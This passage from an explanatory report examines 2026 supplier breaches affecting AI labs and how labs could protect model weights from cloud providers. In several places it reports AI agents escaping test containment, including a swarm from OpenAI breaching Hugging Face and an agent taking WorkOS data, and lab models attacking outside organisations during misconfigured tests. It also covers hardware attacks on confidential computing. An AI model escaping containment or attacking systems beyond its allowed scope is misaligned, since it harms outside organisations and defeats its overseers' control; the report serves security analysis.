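The worm also infected a developer's computer at Mistral, the French AI company, and published malicious versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. These stayed available for roughly three hours, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The npm versions did nothing because they looked for a file that did not exist. The Python version worked on Linux machines, where it fetched a program that harvested credentials. Two of the npm kits were for customers who use Mistral through Azure or Google Cloud,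 so with the correct file name the worm could have spread from a free website tool, through Mistral, to customers of both cloud providers.

Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure. Days later, an account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 Mistral repositories for around $25,000. They supposedly contained five gigabytes of code for training, adjusting and delivering models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the files were genuine. According to Bansal's *TeamPCP Steals 5GB of Mistral AI Source Code via Supply Chain Attack*, Mistral acknowledged a breach but said the attackers had not reached its core repositories or research environments. Even if the files were genuine, they could not have included the weights of a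 two-terabyte model, which would be 400 times larger.

### Testers and model hosts

Labs also share outside companies that test their models. Irregular runs security tests in which a model tries to break into practice systems. If the tester does not isolate those systems properly, the model can attack real ones. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies had involved the same vendor. The Anthropic incidents were probably those Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, when, according to Anadolu Agency, it said its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

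Here the labs' models put other people's computers at risk, and no one has reported a theft from the labs. A testing company can usually do its work by sending requests to a model, without a copy of the weights. But an intruder at the company might find the credentials it uses to access unreleased models, and one company may hold credentials from several labs.

Hugging Face, a site where many AI developers publish their models, was broken into in July 2026. The attackers were a swarm of AI agents that had escaped containment at OpenAI, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported no evidence of tampering with the public models. Tampering would have been a greater danger than theft, since anyone can already download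 those models and an altered copy could reach everyone who did.

### WorkOS

Some supplier breaches expose little more than contact details. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company, took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

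The WorkOS incident seemed more alarming because the company sells login software and has advertised OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, as customers. The outside researcher's agent first broke into WorkOS's sales application on 25 October 2026. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, but by then the agent had finished copying the data in bulk, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). Nothing had limited how many records the agent could request.

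The agent took names, telephone numbers and details of sales and support conversations. WorkOS found that the incident affected only its sales and support systems. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* adds that an independent forensic firm matched the researcher's records against WorkOS's logs, which makes his account of the break-in fairly reliable. How the agent left its test environment is not public.

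The stolen records could still help an attacker write a convincing message to an AI company's staff, because they show who WorkOS's contacts there are and what they discuss. A break-in to the login service itself would be far worse, though it would give the attacker access to model weights only if a lab also used the service for its own engineers.

### The October 2026 breaches

Many developers build AI products on platforms that host their programs and connect them to models. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Wiz analysts Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. They added three more in early November, including Brev, an Nvidia service that gives developers access to machines with AI chips. Intruders may have obtained the keys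 for logging in to Brev customers' machines. Nvidia found unauthorised activity over 16 days but no evidence that anyone had misused the keys.

Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier behind the breaches. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, and Lightning had already been a victim of the campaign that hit TanStack. Railway suspected a weakness in the system that builds its customers' software, while Warp pointed to an outside vendor. The intruders mostly sought the settings where customers store keys to other services, especially AI models. The platforms were therefore alike even though they were separate vendors, because each held many customers' keys, much as Windows machines in 2003 had the same flaw.

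Zeabur decided to close because of its breach. Users of OpenCode reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars for AI they had not used. Someone allegedly stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys that customers had stored at Railway.

Wiz traced the use of two business customers' Amazon Bedrock keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft from the platform, someone tested both keys, along with keys from other organisations, in a one-minute sweep. The intruder's first request, to Claude Fable 5.1, failed, but a later one to Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded. Four days later, a program tried one of the keys on the whole Bedrock catalogue, and the key worked for models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Amazon and others, as well as for older Claude models.

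The intruder then sent about 800,000 requests in thirty hours, and Bedrock answered roughly 90 percent of them. Three quarters of the answers came from Anthropic's Opus models. The theft ended when someone disabled or replaced the key.

One customer's credential thus let a thief use several rival labs' models at once, although the thief never had the weights. Access without the weights can still help someone copy a model if the answers end up in training data. OpenCode and CommandCode attributed the attacks on them to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, the imitator has to pay for its training, and the lab can stop providing answers.

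### Fireworks AI and its customers

The two October breaches at Fireworks AI are the best-documented case of one supplier's failure reaching other AI companies. Fireworks believes the intruders wanted to sell access to AI models, but they also found much other data, including Notion customers' chats, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to categorize users' questions for a statistics feature. The intruders took transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), fewer than one percent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most transcripts did not include the user's name. The transcripts contained whatever users had typed, which might include passwords.

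The intruders got into Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, but Fireworks did not tell its partners until the evening of 2 November. Notion's developers at first thought that only artificial test data had leaked. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks on the morning of 3 November. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real records might be involved, and Notion had a confirmed list of the data two days later. A lab in the same position would have gone about two weeks without knowing what had been stolen.

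Da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Fireworks told Uber, another customer, on 9 October that intruders had used stolen internal credentials. Uber cut its connections to Fireworks and found on 13 October that the intruders had taken drivers' personal data. Inc. Russia put the number of drivers at almost 150,000.

Cursor had the most extensive losses. The company, which SpaceX owns, used Fireworks to train and run AI models and had given it a key to a storage area for sharing data. The intruders obtained the key and copied the contents, mostly 2025 records of sessions in which Cursor's AI agents wrote code for users. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that these records came from users who had not switched on Cursor's privacy mode.

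The shared storage was read-only, but a few records contained credentials that let the intruders into Cursor's internal tools, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). There they took old code repositories, support data and more credentials. Cursor detected the intrusion through its monitoring and cancelled the exposed keys, but the intruders already had a credential that could publish software in Cursor's online store.

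On 29 October the attacker used a key held by Fireworks to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an AI tool for programmers, with an altered version. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it. The altered version tried to give the attacker permanent access to each user's computer, but an essential step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Nobody had broken into Anthropic or altered its official extension. Programmers who had never heard of Fireworks could still have lost control of their computers.

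Of everything Fireworks held, customers' models most resembled a frontier lab's property. Fireworks AI's *Data security* documentation stated in 2025 that the company encrypted stored models, datasets and adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that customise a model. The company did not let customers encrypt their files before sending them. If that was still true in October 2026, encryption would have given little protection against an intruder whom Fireworks' systems took for an employee. The losses Cursor described did not include model weights.

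### Break-ins at single labs

Two other cases in 2026 began with an outside supplier's software and ended inside one lab. OpenAI's public forum ran on Discourse, a forum service. On 23 July three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, found a bug in the way Discourse processed images. They asked a version of Claude available to approved security specialists to write an attack, but it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced a working attack.

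The researchers got into the server behind OpenAI's forum and found users' login tokens, including some OpenAI employees' tokens. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and through one employee's ChatGPT account the researchers could read and suggest changes to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. They proposed a harmless change to a documentation file as proof and stopped. Their AI use cost less than $3,000, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

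Sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by Mint, that the repository held the methods that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but probably not the weights. OpenAI found only "limited reads" of information about its private repositories and code changes. It reduced the permissions of the forum's tokens, and Discourse fixed its bug the day it learned of it.

Google and Hugging Face have also run developer forums on Discourse, so the bug may have exposed users of several forums. Getting from OpenAI's forum to private code depended on the permissions the company had given its own tokens. A supplier's flaw that lets an intruder into several companies can therefore have very different consequences at each one.

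In October a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic through flaws in outside companies' sales and personnel software. Its human researchers failed for a few days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had not accessed its source code or weights.

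Anthropic and Cathedral dispute how serious the break-in was. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral sells cyber defence to the US government, so it has an interest in making threats look serious. But according to Infobae, Alex Stamos, a security specialist who examined the findings for the Washington Post, considered them significant and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

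Infobae described each AI lab as two companies, one that closely guards its models and one that pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as other businesses. This distinction fits the Anthropic case well but the OpenAI case less well, because at OpenAI an ordinary forum provided a route to some of the lab's most valuable code.

### How close the intruders came to weights

Incidents at shared suppliers have affected several AI companies at once, so far exposing credentials, code and customer data. None of the companies involved has reported the theft of a frontier lab's model weights.

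| Supplier | AI companies affected | What was exposed | Nearest approach to weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TanStack, May 2026 | OpenAI, Mistral | Credentials at OpenAI, customer software at Mistral | Staff computers and code repositories |
| Irregular, reported August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Outside systems, to the labs' models | No theft reported |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Customers not named | Contacts, sales and support records | None, login service reportedly unaffected |
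| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Notion, Cursor | Keys, chats, records of coding sessions | Customers' models, according to some accounts |
| Discourse, July 2026 | OpenAI | Employees' login tokens | Private code, probably without weights |

Most of these suppliers had no reason to hold a lab's weights, so the absence of leaked weights is only weak evidence that weights are safe with suppliers that do hold them. Fireworks held its customers' models because its business was running them, and it is the only supplier in the table for which some accounts list models among the exposed data. Amazon also holds working copies of several labs' models in Bedrock in order to run them. It presumably has much stronger defences than a startup, but the breaches at smaller platforms don't establish how well those defences would withstand a comparable intrusion.

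Stolen credentials can also give attackers more access than the first report of a breach suggests. Help Net Security reported that about 64 percent of the working passwords and keys that the security company GitGuardian found on public GitHub pages in 2022 still worked four years later. OpenAI replaced its credentials after the TanStack attack, while Cursor cancelled its exposed keys too late to stop the altered extension. The thieves in October mostly seem to have wanted quick money from reselling access to models. An intelligence service with the same keys could have quietly used them to look for a way to reach the model weights.

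## Whether labs can protect weights from their own providers

An intruder who takes over a cloud provider's administrative tools can do roughly what the provider's staff can. A lab that could keep its weights safe from those staff would also be much safer from the intruder, even if nobody had noticed the break-in. Labs have made written promises about the security of their weights, and chip makers sell hardware meant to hide data from whoever runs the machine.

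### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of these promises use a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A lab reaches a given security level (SL) if it could probably withstand attackers with the resources assigned to that level or any lower one.

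| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
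| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale applies to every place that holds the weights. A lab that has reached SL4 in its own buildings but keeps a full copy with an SL3 provider has only SL3 protection against theft.

Labs do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The outside assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is roughly consistent with her estimate.

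### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made an unusually specific promise in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's levels, though it cites RAND's study as guidance. ASL-3 applied, among other cases, to models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

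Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution and without having established that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists some of the security measures, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold weights, a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions, and control over which software staff computers can run. Anthropic said the measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers.

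The policy aimed to make Anthropic highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. It covered activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-backed groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state-backed groups that single out Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources, because Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

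Anthropic's ASL-3 promise would probably not cover many of the known intrusions into cloud providers. Storm-0558 combined a stolen signing key with a previously unreported flaw, and ASL-3 would have excluded such an attack on Anthropic's weights. The ConnectWise campaign, which used a script to work through a list of tenants, looks more like the broad methods that Anthropic promised to withstand.

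On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first used ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. Anthropic listed the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

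Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to the risk. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but a thief could also publish it, giving everyone a copy without safeguards.

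The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a cloud partner's environment with different safeguards. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to use stopgaps, such as an isolated network for the weights, and delete the weights if those failed.

### The dispute of November 2025

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams. The promise did not exempt teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic sends weights to these companies' ordinary data centres so that Claude can answer requests there. Habryka thought that a team with a senior executive's backing could alter access logs or steer Anthropic's next rented machine to a place of its choosing.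 The team would then have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and a competent team could copy them without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred where Claude's weights were from where customers could buy Claude. That inference works for Amazon's Bedrock, but not for the Claude models that Microsoft sells without hosting them. He also guessed that Microsoft's weaker security would let many attackers without state resources reach Claude's weights, though he said he was not at all confident. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious.

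Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that ASL-3 also covered its cloud deployments. Habryka asked whether this meant that even a provider's executives could not extract the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also considered the scenario out of scope.

The argument then depended on who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the necessary access. He estimated that the group would number 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies who can access the machines. Karnofsky pointed to a broader definition from CISA. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not think thousands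 of people at Anthropic's partners had that.

On Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic had still promised to stop a data-centre technician who has physical access to the machine but no permission to use the weights. He believed Anthropic kept that promise, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether such a technician could technically get the weights out.

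Habryka estimated a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. As an example, he supposed that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing Claude would make that 10 percent more likely. The theft would then be worth 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it would pay off if exposure cost less than 30 percent of that value. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur debating him on Twitter, replied that executives facing prison would not treat it as a business calculation. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

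The cloud companies' motives matter much less if an outsider breaks into one of them to steal the weights. The risk then depends mainly on how much the provider's own access would let the intruder do.

### Amazon's Nitro system

Another commenter, citing Nitro, the hardware and software on which Amazon runs its customers' virtual machines, thought Habryka had confused being near a machine with being able to read its data. Amazon moved networking, storage and management onto separate cards, and left only a small program on the main processor to divide the machine among customers. Amazon's engineers cannot log in to that machine in the usual way and can only send it a limited set of commands. According to Amazon, none of these commands lets them read a customer's memory, and no administrator account overrides this.

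NCC Group, a British security company, reviewed these claims and found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. The review is useful evidence, but Amazon commissioned it, and it examined the design, not every machine in use. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of success.

The commenter's point may matter more for a provider-level compromise. An intruder who breaks into Amazon from abroad has stolen logins and control of administrative tools, but nobody in the data centre to tamper with the hardware. If Nitro works as Amazon describes, such an intruder would have trouble reading the memory of a machine that Anthropic rents.

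Amazon's Nitro system protects a customer's rented machine from the people who run the hardware. In Bedrock, however, the Bedrock team owns the accounts where the models run, so Nitro alone does not keep the weights from that team or from someone using its tools. Amazon built Mantle, its newer software for running models in Bedrock, to shut out its own operators as well. Neither system helps if an intruder forges the login of someone who has permission to copy the weights from storage.

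### Newer policies and other labs

Karnofsky said that including so much detail in the policy had probably been a mistake, and that he would push for the next version to be clearer. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, saying it would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. According to Semafor, the new version dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. The dispute over insiders was about version 2.2, so it does not show what Anthropic now promises about its providers.

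Other labs had promised less in 2025. In his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

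Nevo gave two reasons why labs spend too little on security. A lab bears only part of the harm from a stolen model, and a lab that spends heavily when its competitors don't falls behind them. Both reasons apply to the choice of provider. A lab that insisted on stricter terms than its rivals might wait longer for chips, while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

### Running a model that the provider cannot read

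Confidential computing is the main technical answer to the problem. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It depends on remote attestation, which is cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running.

1. The lab encrypts the weights on its own computers and keeps the key. It gives the provider only the encrypted file.
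2. A rented machine starts. As each layer of software loads, a protected part of the chip records a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs these measurements with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it. The result is the attestation.
4. The lab's key server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of software the lab has approved. It does not have to trust the provider's word or anyone's login.
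5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
6. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from its memory and decrypts the weights there. It encrypts its results before anything else on the machine can read them.

Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that run the lab's approved software would make it harder to steal the weights with a forged login. An intruder with a forged token might still get the file from the provider's storage, but it would be encrypted. An intruder in the control plane could start a new machine and request the key, but the request would fail unless the machine ran the approved software.

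In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a paper on how to run models this way while protecting both the weights and customers' prompts. Habryka wrote that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's own providers did not meet them all. But a company might also publish such a paper to describe what it is already building, so the publication is weak evidence at best.

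Attestation proves which software a machine is running, but not that the software is safe. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the approved program even on a machine that passes every check. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler danger called a composition attack. Each instruction sent to the chip may be harmless and properly approved, but someone who controls the host computer might arrange them in an order that leaks secret data. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

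Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies. The chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, could check the order of the chip's tasks, as in a 2024 prototype called Ascend-CC. A lab could also combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of the large ones leaks anything. The second method does not require the chip maker's cooperation but is more work for the lab.

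Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips support confidential computing, but they still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify the code they run. The lab must therefore trust two chips, often from different companies, and a serious flaw in either may let a thief steal the weights. The systems that manage the servers are another weak point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a break-in to these systems, such as the small controllers that operators use to restart and update servers remotely, can spread across a whole cluster of chips.

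### Keys that the lab holds

Cloud customers can already keep some control of their encryption keys without confidential computing. The provider normally creates and stores the key, but customers can manage it themselves in the provider's key management service or keep it outside the cloud on their own equipment. With an external key, the provider's storage must send a request to the customer's equipment each time it needs to unlock a file. Amazon and Google have offered external keys for several years.

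An encryption key held outside the provider's service protects weights better than one held inside it, which an intruder with a forged login can still use. With an external key, the lab sees every request to use it, can refuse unusual ones, and can cut off the provider at once. If an intruder at Amazon copied a lab's encrypted weights over a weekend, the lab could withdraw the key on Monday, and the copy would be useless unless the intruder had already decrypted it.

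The lab's equipment may be unable to verify who is requesting the key to the weights. An intruder who controls the provider's systems can make a theft look like an ordinary request to load the model. Attestation lets the lab send the key only to a machine that has proved what software it is running. Without it, the lab has to judge each request by its time, frequency and apparent origin.

Withdrawing a key stops new machines from loading the model, but it does not erase the weights from machines that already have them. For a service such as Bedrock, the lab would have to let Amazon's accounts use the key all day.

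External keys also bring back the conflict between preventing theft and preventing outages. If a lab's key equipment fails, the lab cannot start new copies of its model on any cloud that depends on that equipment, however many providers it uses. The lab could build several sets, but an intruder would then have more sets to attack.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the hardware behind confidential computing. Each required someone to open a server and attach a device to its memory. The device cost about $50 for one attack and less than $1,000 for the others.

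| Attack | Researchers | What it defeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and others | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's attestation on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel's and AMD's newer protections on servers with current DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's |

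Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the makers of commercial confidential computing do not account for physical attacks. A customer who worries about the provider's own technicians, as Habryka did, is therefore relying on the hardware for protection its makers do not promise.

An intruder who compromises a provider remotely could still use WireTap and TEE.fail, even though these attacks require fitting a device to a server, which the intruder cannot do in a locked data centre. Both attacks could extract the secret key with which a machine signs its attestations. The intruder could take the key from a server they had bought, then use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. A lab that accepted any valid Intel signature might send its decryption key to that machine.

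Labs can guard against this by keeping a list of the individual machines they rent and releasing keys only to those. The list must be reliable, however, and its obvious source is the provider. If an intruder can add a machine to the provider's inventory, the list offers much less protection.

### Chip makers as shared vendors

A lab that uses attestation shifts part of its trust from the cloud company to the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer builds the identity key into each chip and signs the firmware that controls its protections. Anyone who stole the firmware signing key might be able to switch off the protections on every chip of that type, much as the key stolen in 2023 let attackers into mailboxes across Exchange Online. The supply is also concentrated, with Intel and AMD making most of the processors that protect rented machines and Nvidia making most of the AI chips.

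Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and Claude runs on both. On these chips the provider is also the manufacturer, so an attestation is Amazon or Google vouching for itself. That can still protect against an intruder who has reached only the cloud business, if the company keeps its chip-signing keys somewhere separate, but it does little against the company itself.

Confidential computing moves some of the labs' shared dependence from the cloud provider to the chip maker, as a small change to the earlier model illustrates. Suppose four labs share one provider with an invented 2 percent yearly risk of a break-in, and all use confidential computing, which attackers can defeat in one year out of ten. If the labs rely on the same chips, the chance that all four lose their weights in a year falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If each lab relies on a different chip maker and the chips'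 weaknesses are independent, each lab's own risk is still 0.2 percent, but the chance that all four lose their weights in the same year is only 0.0002 percent.

Using the same chips at all four labs therefore protects weights far better than having no protection, but far less well than using four different designs. A thief who found a flaw in the chips would still have to break into a provider. Four independent designs are hard to find, though, and researchers may scrutinize each one less than they would a single popular design.

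### The SL5 standard

The most ambitious plan, from the SL5 Task Force, does without the provider's control plane. The task force wants labs to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, which describes the group's aim in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* as letting American labs switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute thought that, if nothing changed, labs would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5.

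Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of the standard in March 2026. They thank Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, among others, for contributions, though neither necessarily endorsed the whole text. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

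A lab following the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed programs could run. A stolen Entra ID or Amazon login would not directly help an attacker there, because the outside systems that accept it would have no link to the enclave.

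The draft also relies on the size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to copy the model. At one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. The same limit would allow roughly 11 gigabytes of answers a day, enough to send about 2.7 million people four kilobytes of text each. A lab serving a hundred times as many people would need a limit a hundred times higher, which would let a thief copy the model in less than two days.

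The method therefore suits a lab's internal research far better than a popular product. The SL5 network would have no publicly reachable parts, and a lab that followed the draft could not sell the protected model through Bedrock or Azure. A weaker version, such as the limits on outgoing data in ASL-3, is compatible with commercial service, but its value depends on how much traffic the lab has to allow.

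The buildings would follow the rules for US facilities that handle secret intelligence:

- Walls, floors and ceilings would form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio signals, because a skilled eavesdropper can reconstruct data from a machine's electrical emissions.
- People would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind someone else.
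- Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and suppliers' staff without the highest clearance would need a constant escort.

These rules address Habryka's scenario, because a provider's executive could not send a team to the machine unnoticed. They would also exclude the ordinary data centres that labs rent today.

No AI chip now on sale meets all of the draft's requirements. The chip, rather than the host computer, would have to control who can read the chip's memory. It would also have to encrypt traffic to neighbouring chips, accept only signed code and resist physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate for them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues list whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

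Under the draft, labs would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance and pass their security terms down to subcontractors, with checks on suppliers four or five steps removed. This is close to the map of hidden dependencies that Ford proposed in 2012. The draft calls for diverse suppliers in one place, for encrypted traffic between buildings, which would have to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. A thief would have to defeat both, so the second supplier reduces the risk of theft, unlike a second cloud that holds another full copy of the weights.

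Private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether their system of background checks would be good enough without government help. Another weakness is that each company's own security chief would certify its buildings. The limit on data leaving an enclave may also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks.

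Nevo thought a highly secure data centre was unlikely without government support. He proposed that the government start with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, then build full-scale centres with private partners for tens of billions of dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's security levels to research know-how, also concluded that the two highest levels might require government help.

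The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted more general security guidance for AI data centres, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* and expects that it may become part of federal purchasing requirements and ordinary commercial practice. If it does, a lab could ask a cloud company to meet a public standard instead of negotiating its own terms in private.
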